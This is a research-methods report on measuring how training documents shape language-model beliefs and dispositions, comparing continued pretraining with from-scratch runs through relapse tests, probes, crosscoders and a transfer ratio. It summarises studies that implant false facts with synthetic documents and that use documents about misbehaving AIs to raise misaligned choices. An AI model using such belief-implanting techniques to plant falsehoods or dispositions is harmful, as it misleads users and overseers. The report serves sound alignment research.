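Evidence from synthetic documents is harder to interpret. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion for animals. Its score then fell from 77 to 48 per cent after further training on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, and rose to 52 after 5,000. A comparison model trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40, 42 and 52 per cent at the same points, so the gap closed partly because the comparison model improved. Generic instruction tuning also raised the score of an untreated base model from 10 to between 17 and 20 per cent. Without an untreated control that goes through the same neutral training, we can't tell how much of the original effect disappeared.

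Brazilek and Tidmarsh added documents to a model that was already instruction-tuned, and they suggest this is why their effect faded while Tice and colleagues' persisted. But supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced the effect in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the order of training can't be the whole explanation.

### How plausibility affects implanted beliefs

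If earlier learning causes resistance, documents should be less effective when they contradict something the model knows well. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on one fact at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents (about 20 million tokens) and the same number of web documents.

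Most beliefs survived direct challenges, including instructions to reason from first principles and a four-turn debate with another model. The most implausible ones were fragile and could hold up in one test but fail in another. For example, the model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

The number of documents needed also depended on plausibility. Beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, but belief in the most implausible facts kept increasing with more documents. The variety of documents also mattered for these facts. For one of them, the belief rate was 80 per cent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 per cent after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated ones.

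Slocum and colleagues could partly predict the outcome before training. They gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false answers. On most measures, these log-probabilities accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between facts. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility predicted the outcome less well. The same check takes little compute, so someone planning a data experiment could run it on a base model to find out which documents are likely to be harder for it to learn.

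*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) suggests that the training method also affects how firmly models hold beliefs. Models trained to adopt whatever facts a prompt supplied abandoned them more easily under repeated push-back than models trained directly on documents about a single fact. However, the single-fact models had 10,000 documents each, while the others had 200 to 500 per fact, so the amount of text may explain part of the difference.

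Both studies are about facts. Slocum and colleagues also used a model that had already been trained as an assistant, and they list values among the things still to be tested. Prior probability may be a weaker predictor for dispositions than for facts, because a disposition has no single correct answer that the model could already know.

### Pushing the model in both directions

A researcher can look for resistance by training the model towards a disposition and away from it with equal doses.

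1. Write each scenario twice, with opposite behaviour. Use the same generator model and keep the lengths similar.
2. Train an "up" branch on one version, a "down" branch on the other and a control branch on unrelated synthetic documents. Give all three the same replay, schedule and number of tokens.
3. Convert each branch's rate to log-odds, L, and calculate the two shifts:

   u = L(up) − L(control)

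   d = L(control) − L(down)

4. Repeat every branch with at least three seeds, and compare the number of tokens needed to produce the same shift in each direction.

If d is much larger than u, the model's existing dispositions may be weakening the effect of the upward push. Baines and colleagues trained base models on documents favouring either their fictional charter or profit, at the same dose, and their results illustrate the calculation. The percentages show how often the models chose the charter's crew after fine-tuning on examples that fit both motives.

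| Model and dose | Control | Charter documents | Profit documents | u | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million tokens | 37% | 90% | 5% | 2.73 | 2.41 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million tokens | 43% | 75% | 12% | 1.38 | 1.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens | 22% | 65% | 12% | 1.88 | 0.73 |

For GLM, the shifts were 53 and 32 percentage points but nearly equal in log-odds. The profit documents shifted Gemma 3 12B much less, perhaps because it already rarely followed the charter.

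If the control's log-odds are too high by e, u is too small by e and d is too large by e, so u − d is too low by 2e. The controls for Gemma 3 27B ranged from 26 to 43 per cent across doses, a difference of 0.76 in log-odds. Choosing one end of that range instead of the other would change u − d by 1.5. If compute is limited, any extra seeds should therefore go to the control.

### Asymmetry without an earlier disposition

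A difference between the two shifts doesn't prove that an earlier disposition interfered. In the from-scratch models of Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AIs shifted the log-odds of a misaligned choice by −2.11, from 45 to 9 per cent. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate from 45 to 51 per cent, a much smaller shift:

ln(0.51/0.49) − ln(0.45/0.55) = 0.04 + 0.20 = +0.24

The downward shift is nearly nine times as large, although both models started from random weights, so neither had an earlier disposition to counteract the documents. The questions without matching documents showed a similar fall and almost no rise.

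Several things could explain this asymmetry. The web text in both corpora already contained many stories about dangerous AIs, so adding more may have had little effect. One set of documents may have been more convincing than the other. The baseline of 45 per cent could also partly reflect confusion, since a model that picks options at random scores 50 per cent. But the test did leave room for a larger increase, since the model given the misbehaving-AI documents in continued pretraining reached 73.5 per cent before post-training.

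For the continued-pretraining models, the shifts were −4.5 and +1.2, a ratio of less than four to one. A researcher who had only these models might have concluded that the baseline was hard to misalign. But the asymmetry is even larger in the from-scratch models, so the documents, the surrounding text or the test could explain all of the asymmetry in the continued-pretraining models.

To attribute an asymmetry to an earlier disposition, a researcher needs either a pair of models trained from scratch on the same two sets of documents or a second base model with a different initial disposition. If the direction of the larger shift changes with the base model's initial disposition, interference is a more likely explanation. If the direction stays the same, the documents or the test more likely caused the asymmetry.

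### Measuring what remains after neutral training

The relapse test continues from the same three branches. The researcher trains each on the same ordinary text, after removing anything about the behaviour, and tests them at several points. The share that remains is

retention = (shift from the control after neutral training) ÷ (shift from the control before it)

The control also goes through the neutral training. If an old disposition is pulling the model back, the branch trained against it should have lower retention than the control.

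The two branches should start the neutral phase with shifts from the control of about the same size, since a larger shift may shrink faster just because it is larger. The researcher can match them by taking an earlier checkpoint from the branch that moved further, then lowering the learning rate in the same way for all the branches.

Tice and colleagues' continued-pretraining models show why matching matters. After post-training, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs kept about 24 per cent of its shift in log-odds on the article questions, and the one trained on text about misbehaving AIs kept about 37 per cent. This difference doesn't show that the baseline was pulling the first model back towards misalignment, because that model's shift was nearly four times as large to begin with and ended at a rate below 1 per cent, where small errors make a large difference in log-odds. Post-training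 also included safety examples, so it wasn't neutral.

If both shifts disappear, a relearning test on the original documents can show whether any trace of the shifts remains, using the control as the reference.

Training nine branches (three conditions with three seeds each) on the 2-billion-token schedule described earlier would take about 675 H100-hours. Training each branch on another 500 million neutral tokens would add about 170 H100-hours in total.

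### Reducing the interference

An earlier checkpoint has been trained on less text that could have formed the disposition. Ji and colleagues' TinyLlama results suggest that it should also rebound less, although checkpoints trained on as little as 0.1 trillion tokens still rebounded. Starting earlier means either training a longer branch or accepting a weaker model.

Using fictional subject matter, such as Baines and colleagues' charter, avoids interference from specific beliefs the model already has, but not from its general leanings. The main drawback is the time needed to invent a consistent set of rules and write new tests.

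Choosing a base with a starting rate between about 30 and 70 per cent leaves room for the rate to rise or fall. Testing the candidates takes little compute, but the most suitable one may be less capable than the model the researcher wanted to study. In a two-option test, a rate near 50 per cent can also mean that the model doesn't understand the questions. Adding questions in the same format that have an obvious right answer helps to check for this.

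## Checking what has changed inside the model

A relapse test can detect an old disposition only through the model's answers. Researchers can also examine the weights and the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Patterns of activations that stand for concepts such as honesty are called *representations*. Researchers want to know whether continued pretraining revised the representations behind a behaviour or made a shallow change that left them in place.

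The difference matters because two models can score the same on a test but respond differently to further training or unusual prompts. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found an example in small models that write children's stories. They pretrained one model on stories that included plot twists, then finetuned it not to write them. They pretrained a control model on stories without twists. The finetuned model stands for continued pretraining from a released checkpoint, and the control stands for training from scratch on filtered text.

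At first, both models put twists in 12 per cent of their stories. The researchers then trained both to write twists. After 30 steps, the rates were 56 per cent for the finetuned model and 31 per cent for the control, and after 300 steps they were 69 and 44 per cent. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. These rates may come from very few stories, since nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth. The training loss is stronger evidence. The finetuned models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

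### Methods of comparison

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. For an activation vector h, it computes w · h + b and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. To study a disposition, a researcher could run the model on scenarios followed by an aligned or a misaligned action, and train a probe at each layer to tell the two apart. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it to choose an action.

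Training a probe on the control branch and applying it unchanged to the treated branch is more informative than training a new probe for each. If the original probe fails on the treated branch but a newly trained one succeeds, the model still contains the information but represents it differently.

Two branches from the same checkpoint start with identical representations, so a researcher can compare them by running both on the same text and subtracting one branch's activations from the other's at each layer. The average difference shows where the branches have diverged, but not whether the divergence affects behaviour.

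Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, test for an effect by replacing part of the activation. Let u be δ scaled to length one. For each token, they change the treated model's activation to

h_treated + u × (u · (h_control − h_treated))

This intervention replaces the treated model's value along one direction with the control's and leaves every other direction unchanged. If that restores the control's choices, the treatment changed the model's choices mainly through that direction at that layer.

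Subtraction doesn't work for models that started from different random weights, because neuron 10 in one may do the job of neuron 500 in the other. *Centred kernel alignment* avoids this problem. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations on the same tokens, one row per token, with each column's mean subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. The directions with the most variation dominate it, so a score near 1 can hide a small change that matters a great deal for behaviour.

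**Size and rank of the weight change.** For each weight matrix W, the change is ΔW = W_treated − W_control, and its relative size is ‖ΔW‖/‖W_control‖. The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Almost any full training run gives a ΔW of full rank, so it is more informative to count how many of the largest singular values (the strengths of those directions) are needed to reach 90 per cent of the sum of all the squared singular values.

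A low rank suggests a narrow change, unless the researcher trained low-rank adapters, which limit the rank in advance. Neither the size nor the rank of the change shows what it does.

A sparse dictionary describes each activation vector as a sum of a few *features* from a large set of learned directions, many of which people can interpret. Dictionaries trained separately on two models number their features differently, so *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) pairs features from successive checkpoints when their activations rise and fall on the same texts.

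A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by training a single dictionary on several models at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this method to pretraining checkpoints. With x_c as the activation vector at checkpoint c, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(sum over checkpoints of E_c x_c + b)

reconstruction of x_c = D_c f + b_c

The vector f holds the strength of each feature and is the same for all checkpoints, while each checkpoint has its own matrices E_c and D_c. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the use of many features. For two checkpoints, the researcher then compares the lengths of feature i's columns in D₁ and D₂:

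‖D₂,ᵢ‖ / (‖D₁,ᵢ‖ + ‖D₂,ᵢ‖)

A value near 0 means the feature belongs to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs to the second, and a value of about 0.5 means both checkpoints share it. To find out whether the model uses a feature, Bayazit and colleagues estimate how much deleting it would lower the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. A study of dispositions could compare the aligned and misaligned options instead. A crosscoder can't show anything about the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct.

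**Interpolation between weights.** The researcher mixes two models, A and B, in varying proportions:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the loss might stay low or rise and fall again. The *barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line between the losses of A and B. If there is almost no barrier, the two models lie in one low-loss region. This is probably true of short branches from the same checkpoint, and the partial success of grafting also suggests that small weight changes roughly add up. A barrier between branches would therefore be notable, but its absence would not show whether the change was superficial or thorough. Between models trained independently from scratch, a barrier may reflect only a different order of neurons, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

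### Small finetunes

Jain and colleagues call a thin change a *wrapper*. They trained small transformers to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar. In one condition, the models almost always counted *a* in pretraining and then learned to count *b* in finetuning. In some finetuning sets, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could answer correctly by still counting *a* and adding one.

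After finetuning at one hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons largely restored the model's ability to count *a* and reduced its accuracy on *b*. Linear probes could still recover the number of *a*s from the activations. After finetuning at ten times that rate, the probes did worse if the model had rarely counted *b* in pretraining.

This result may not hold for continued pretraining because it depends on the learning rate. The example schedule for 2 billion tokens peaks at a tenth of the original peak. If the original rate followed a cosine schedule down to zero, its average was about half its peak, so the new peak would be about a fifth of that average. That is twice the higher rate that Jain and colleagues used, so the old representations might change more.

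Minder and colleagues examined 33 narrowly finetuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which had been trained on synthetic documents about false facts. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences between their middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. When they converted these averages into tokens, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 were relevant to the finetuning subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the tokens included words about cooking.

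The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which also sent five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad finetuning subject for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that had 50 prompts but no access to the activations. The traces were just as easy to detect when the researchers compared the finetuned assistant with its base model, although that difference also included all the changes from post-training.

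Replacing the activation along δ made the models worse at predicting their finetuning documents. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary web text. Minder and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted. Every document in the finetuning set was about the same subject, so a constant push towards that subject lowered the loss.

Mixing in pretraining text weakened the traces. With one web document for every synthetic one, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the broad subject. But Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well. The example schedule is half replay, so it should remove most of the trace, but the researcher should check that the model has still learned from the documents. The traces were also weak or absent after broad chat training, so ordinary training on varied text may not produce them.

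Nutter and colleagues used probes trained on unrelated true and false statements to study how document training affects a model's internal distinction between real and made-up things. In the original Qwen3-14B assistant, the probes scored real things 30.0 points higher than made-up ones. The gap shrank to 18.6 points with grafting and 9.7 with direct training of the assistant.

The probes and the models' answers pointed to different causes of the damage, so a researcher's description of it would have depended on which measure they used. When completing sentences, the models treated made-up things as more real than before. In the probes, the scores for made-up things hardly rose, but those for real things fell from 76 per cent to 67 with grafting and 60 with direct training.

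### Continued pretraining

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) followed models of up to 1.3 billion parameters as they trained on fictional biographies. At successive checkpoints, they looked for a *circuit*, meaning a small set of attention heads and other components, with the connections between them, that could recall the new facts with at least 70 per cent of the full model's performance. For GPT-2 Small, they kept 8,000 connections in the circuit.

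To measure how far a circuit relies on a few connections, they used its entropy:

H = −sum over connections of P(e) × log P(e)

P(e) is connection e's share of the total importance. Entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with the turning point at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. Before the turning point, attention heads that help extract the answer appeared in the middle and later layers of the two GPT-2 models. Afterwards, the circuit's structure changed little, and the model improved mainly by storing richer information about each person in its earlier layers.

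The researchers also tested the set of connections from one checkpoint at all the others. In GPT-2 Small, sets from after the turning point eventually performed 54 per cent better on average than sets from before it. Continued pretraining had therefore changed which components the model used, as well as how well they performed. This is evidence against a purely thin change, but only for new facts. The training did not have to overturn an existing disposition, and there were no from-scratch models for comparison. The models also learned facts faster when those facts extended something they already knew, so the new circuits may have built on old representations.

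Liew and Kato studied optimisation rather than representations in continuations of billions of tokens. When they continued training a billion-parameter model on code, the gradients were larger if the base had been trained for longer. They suggest that long pretraining leaves the weights in a region where the loss on new data is steep. The size of the weights and the variability of the training curves showed no clear trend with the length of pretraining. The sharpest curvature of the loss tended to rise with longer pretraining when they measured it on code or mathematics, but not on the original kind of text. These measurements may help explain why further tokens help less in a heavily trained base, but they don't show whether the old representations survive.

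### From-scratch runs

Bayazit and colleagues found that OLMo 1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its middle-layer activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Because internal change can continue long after a test score has settled, internal measures need a control branch too.

A feature's effect can also nearly disappear and then return. In Pythia 1B, one feature responded to "man", usually as a singular noun. Bayazit and colleagues added up the sizes of its estimated effects on agreement at three checkpoints. The checkpoint at 1 billion tokens accounted for 52 per cent of the sum, the one at 4 billion for 1 per cent and the one at 286 billion for 46 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the first two checkpoints would have concluded that the model no longer used the feature.

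*Learning to Read Out* (2026) covers more of training, with dictionaries for 32 checkpoints each of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The dictionaries describe only the weights that turn the last layer's activations into token predictions, but they are public, as is one for Olmo 2 7B.

None of these internal analyses compares a model trained from scratch with the treatment documents to a branch given the same documents in continued pretraining. The story-writing models come closest, but their late training was a short finetune. Sam and colleagues used activation classifiers to compare the effects of introducing safety data at different points in pretraining, but they did not include a branch from a finished model.

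Tice and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could make the comparison. The most useful models are those trained on documents about misbehaving AIs, because inserting the documents early and late had opposite effects after post-training. If Li and colleagues are right, the model that received the documents throughout should have a more separate direction for misaligned behaviour. A researcher could use a probe to find that direction in each base model, remove it, and measure both the misaligned choices and the loss on ordinary text. Removal should increase that loss less in the model that received the documents throughout. With one run per condition, though, a small difference could be chance.

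### Checks for two branches and a day of compute

Suppose a researcher has a treated and a control branch of a 7-billion-parameter model, both trained on the 2-billion-token schedule, and a server with eight H100s for 24 hours.

1. **Train a second control with a different seed.** This takes about 75 H100-hours, or a little over nine hours on the server. The differences between the two controls show how much variation to expect without the intervention.

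2. **Measure the weight change in every layer.** Compare its relative size and its count of important singular values with the same figures for the two controls.

3. **Interpolate between the branches.** Test 11 mixtures, from λ = 0 to λ = 1, on a million tokens of ordinary text. Each takes less than a minute on one H100. Run the disposition test on each mixture too, to see whether the behaviour changes gradually or suddenly.

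4. **Compare activations on unrelated web text and on the disposition questions.** A large average difference on the web text suggests a general bias towards the documents' subject. Replace the activation along that direction with the control's and repeat the disposition test.

5. **Train probes on the first control and apply them to the other two branches.** Use separate questions for training and testing. If accuracy falls in the treated branch but not in the second control, train new probes on the treated branch.

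6. **Retrain the treated branch towards the old behaviour.** As in other relearning tests, the speed of the return shows how much has survived, given a model that never had the behaviour as a reference. A run of 50 million tokens takes about two H100-hours.

There is also time to train a crosscoder within the day. For two models of this size, collecting activations from 400 million tokens (the amount Bayazit and colleagues used) and training the dictionary would take at least six H100-hours. A crosscoder is worth adding if the probes show a change that the researcher can't interpret.

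The change is probably shallow if probes trained on the control still work in the treated branch, replacing one direction restores most of the control's choices, and the old behaviour returns quickly with retraining. In that case, later training will probably weaken the effect. If the checks disagree, the researcher should give the relearning result the most weight, because it directly measures how the model responds to further training.

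## Checking the shortcut against a small from-scratch run

Published comparisons of continued pretraining with training from scratch used particular documents, models and tests, and their results differ. A researcher with other documents can make the same comparison in a model small enough to train from scratch, then use it to correct the results of continued pretraining in a large model.

### The six runs

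| Run | Starts from | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Small scratch control | Random weights | Ordinary corpus |
| Small scratch treated | Random weights | Same corpus, with the documents replacing a little of it |
| Small control branch | The finished small scratch control | Replay and unrelated synthetic documents |
| Small treated branch | The finished small scratch control | Replay and the documents under study |
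| Large control branch | A large released base model | Same as the small control branch |
| Large treated branch | The same large base model | Same as the small treated branch |

Because the small branches start from the scratch control, the researcher knows exactly what data they have already been trained on. A small released model can replace the control if its corpus and training code are public. Qi and colleagues released both for their models of 1 and 4 billion parameters, so a researcher could train only the treated model. However, with a single released control, the researcher can't measure how much repeated runs vary.

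The small treated branch should get the same number of document tokens as the small scratch treated model, to avoid the difference in dose that complicates Tice and colleagues' comparison. The large branches should use the same documents, token counts and replay share as the small branches, and their peak learning rate should be the same fraction of the original peak.

### The transfer ratio

Let L be the log-odds of the behaviour. The two effects defined at the start of the report are then

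W = L(small scratch treated) − L(small scratch control)

M = L(small treated branch) − L(small control branch)

and the *transfer ratio* is

r = M / W

- If r is near 1, the shortcut gives about the right shift.
- If r is well below 1, the shortcut understates the effect of training from scratch.
- If r is above 1, the shortcut overstates it, usually because recent text counts for more.
- If r is negative, the shortcut gives the wrong sign.

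Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their late-training result is a lower bound, which would mean r is below 1. They also note that recency may have amplified the result, which would mean r is above 1.

The rates Tice and colleagues published are enough to calculate r for their models. The figures for the post-trained models are from tests without a system prompt.

| Documents and test | Shift from scratch | Shift from continued pretraining | r |
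|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved AIs, base model, article questions | −2.08 | −4.49 | 2.2 |
| Well-behaved AIs, post-trained, article questions | −1.26 | −1.10 | 0.9 |
| Misbehaving AIs, post-trained, article questions | −0.38 | +0.45 | −1.2 |
| Misbehaving AIs, base model, textbook questions | +0.02 | +1.17 | 56 |

These values apply to one study's recipe, which used unequal doses and had no control branch. They also show that r can change during post-training, so a researcher making a claim about assistants has to post-train the small models and measure r again.

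The r of 56 is meaningless because its denominator is too uncertain. From-scratch training on documents about misbehaving AIs moved the rate on textbook questions from 39.6 to 40.1 per cent, with standard errors across question formats of about 2 points and 1 point. In log-odds, the shift is 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.09, so the true shift could be zero or negative, and dividing by the estimate can give almost any r, of either sign.

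### How to put an interval on r

A value of r is compatible with the data if M − rW is close enough to zero. If the errors in M and W are independent, the 95 per cent interval contains every r for which

|M − rW| ≤ t × √(SE_M² + r² × SE_W²)

SE_M and SE_W are the standard errors of the two shifts, calculated from repeated training runs. With three runs of each of the four small models and a pooled estimate of their variation, t is about 2.3. If W is less than t standard errors from zero, the formula doesn't give a finite interval, and the researcher shouldn't use r to correct anything. More seeds, a larger dose, or a test on which the scratch pair differs more might help.

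### A worked example

The models and rates here are invented. The small model has 1 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens. In the treated version, 200 million of those tokens come from the documents under study. Each branch trains on 400 million tokens, half of them replay. The large base has 32 billion parameters and has already trained on 6 trillion tokens. The behaviour is choosing a misaligned action, and each rate summarises three runs. The two columns before the last use the six-operations formula and the speed implied by the GPU-hours that Tice and colleagues reported.

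| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations per run | H100-hours per run | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scratch control | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 105 | 40% |
| Small scratch treated | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 105 | 25% |
| Small control branch | 1 billion | 400 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | 38% |
| Small treated branch | 1 billion | 400 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | 15% |
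| Large control branch | 32 billion | 400 million | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 67 | 30% |
| Large treated branch | 32 billion | 400 million | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 67 | 12% |

With three seeds each, the 18 runs take about 1,050 H100-hours. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports the compute for small experiments as a fraction of the compute for the full-size run they stand in for. By that measure, the whole design uses about a thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain the large model once.

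The calculation has four steps.

1. The scratch shift, W, is ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.40/0.60), or −0.69.
2. The branch shift, M, is ln(0.15/0.85) − ln(0.38/0.62), or −1.25. So r is 1.8, and the shortcut overstates the effect.
3. Suppose each shift has a standard error of 0.12. The formula then gives an interval for r of 1.2 to 3.1.
4. The large branches differ by −1.15. Dividing by 1.8 gives −0.64, which would take the large control's 30 per cent to about 18 per cent. The ends of the interval for r give 14 and 23 per cent.

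The shift in the large branches is also uncertain. If its standard error is also 0.12, combining the extremes of both uncertainties widens the range to about 12 to 24 per cent. Training on these documents throughout pretraining would probably lower the large model's rate, but probably by less than the 18 points that the branches show.

If the small treated model trained from scratch had scored 37 per cent instead of 25, W would be −0.13, about one standard error from zero, and r would be 9.8. The formula would rule out only values of r between about −8 and 3. The large branches would still show what late training does, but the researcher would have no basis for a correction.

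The researcher should also say whether the predicted from-scratch run would keep the number of document tokens fixed or keep their share of the corpus fixed. The small model's documents came to 200 million tokens, which was 1 per cent of its corpus but would be only 0.003 per cent of the large model's. Keeping the share at 1 per cent would take 60 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of documents is enough as models grow.

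### Whether r holds in a larger model

Dividing the large model's shift by the small model's r assumes that r is the same at both sizes. This assumption can hold even if larger models respond more strongly to the documents. If they respond twice as strongly in both designs, M and W both double and r stays the same. The ratio changes only if size changes the response to early and late exposure by different factors.

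Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and each related study covers only one design. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran the same set of data experiments on models of 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained from scratch, and the effects generally grew with size. Some effects appeared only above a certain size. For example, only models with at least 546 million parameters could solve the added mathematics problems. Baines and colleagues' main test found a similar threshold for late training, where documents changed the behaviour of every model except the smallest. So both W and M can grow with size, but these studies can't show whether they grow at the same rate.

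In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten corpora to test whether small models respond to a change of corpus as larger ones do. The losses of 57-million-parameter models correlated highly with those of 760-million-parameter models, although the small models used 1/175 of the compute. On some tests, the correlation was high even where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. With 40-million-parameter models, the correlation was much weaker on two of the six test sets, both of them question-answering tests.

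*DataDecide* (2025) compares 25 corpora, with three seeds each. Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models picked the better corpus for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80 per cent of pairs. This is encouraging for predicting the sign of an effect but less helpful for estimating r, because the same corpus can be better at both model sizes by different amounts.

Training settings can also reverse a small-scale result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version of it, using a 125-million-parameter model. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which corpus came out ahead. They explain this with an approximation for one training step at learning rate η:

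change in validation loss ≈ −η × a + (η²/2) × c

Here a measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and c measures how sharply the validation loss curves in the direction of the step. At a moderate learning rate η, the second term can outweigh a difference in the first. With the learning rate lowered from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets had a rank correlation above 0.95 with that of a tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

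A learning rate that low may prevent a small model from showing a disposition at all, so it isn't an obvious choice for the scratch pair. It would be more practical to train the pair at two ordinary learning rates and check whether W keeps its sign and approximate size. Adding a second small size, such as 300 million parameters, would test the main assumption directly. If r rises from 1.2 at 300 million parameters to 1.8 at 1 billion, it is hard to justify applying 1.8 to a model 32 times larger.

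### Published attempts at calibration

No published study appears to have calculated r at small scale and used it to correct a result from a large model. Developers do, however, use late training to judge new data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes taking a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and lowering its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, 30 per cent of them from the dataset being tested. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI ran 19 shorter tests of this kind on mathematics data, using 130 billion tokens in total.

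*Zyda-2* (2024) reports that continuing to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model showed which dataset was better more clearly than training small models from scratch did. This is useful to a developer choosing data for a late stage, but the dataset that looks better in such a test could still be the worse choice for use throughout pretraining.

The closest thing to a calibration is a study of dose, *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2025). The researchers continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model for six lengths, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens, with 10 per cent new text. They subtracted the score of an equally long run without the new text from each run's score. On medical questions, web text rephrased by a language model did better than filtered web text in short runs but worse in longer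 ones. If r varies with dose in a similar way, a value measured at 200 million tokens won't apply at 2 billion. Small branches take little compute, so it makes sense to measure r at two or three doses.

The design could be much more informative if it put several experiments into one run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did. Their ten experiments changed 1.8 per cent of the tokens, and accuracy on unrelated questions was 55.2 per cent, against 55.5 for the unmodified model. A researcher could add ten small sets of documents, each about a different behaviour, to the scratch treated model and give each set its own small branch. That yields ten pairs of W and M from the same scratch runs. If the pairs, when plotted, lie close to a straight line through zero, the slope of that line is a better guide than any single ratio. If they scatter, r depends on the documents, and an r measured on one set shouldn't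 be applied to another. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that experiments on similar behaviours may interfere with each other.

### What to report

- **Base models and checkpoints:** names, sizes, file revisions and steps, and whether the optimizer state was available.
- **What is known of their data:** the corpus or its description, any midtraining mix, and the results of searches for text like the documents.
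- **Schedule:** warmup, peak rate as a number and as a fraction of the original peak, decay, batch size and steps.
- **Replay:** its source, its tokens and its share of the continuation. Qi and colleagues recommend about 5 per cent, but their best mix had 8 billion replay tokens out of 50 billion, which is 16 per cent of the continuation and 5 per cent of the original pretraining.
- **Intervention tokens:** the number in each run, their share of the text and how often each document repeats.
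- **Control branch:** what it read in place of the documents, and any difference from the treated branch's schedule.
- **Small-scale results:** all four rates, the number of seeds, W and M with their standard errors, and r with its interval, even if the interval is unbounded.
- **Tests after further training:** each post-training stage, with the rates for both branches before and after it.

### Wording the claim

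The first sentence below needs only the two large branches:

After late exposure to 200 million tokens of these documents, the model chose the misaligned action 12 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a control branch.

A claim about pretraining needs all six runs and has to include the assumption about size:

> "Pretraining exposure would shift this model's choices in the same direction, to roughly 12 to 24 per cent, if the transfer ratio we measured at 1 billion parameters also holds at 32 billion."

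A claim about filtering needs different evidence. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that an intervention can show that some text is a cause of a behaviour without showing that it is the only one. If other text also produces the behaviour, removing these documents won't prevent it. A researcher could repeat the six runs with filtered text, but late filtering may hardly change the branches. M and r would then both be close to zero, and dividing the large model's shift by r would give a wildly uncertain answer. The claim should therefore rest on the small scratch pair:

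> "Our 1-billion-parameter models never showed this behaviour when we pretrained them without these documents, so filtering would prevent it in models like these. We have not tested this in a larger model."
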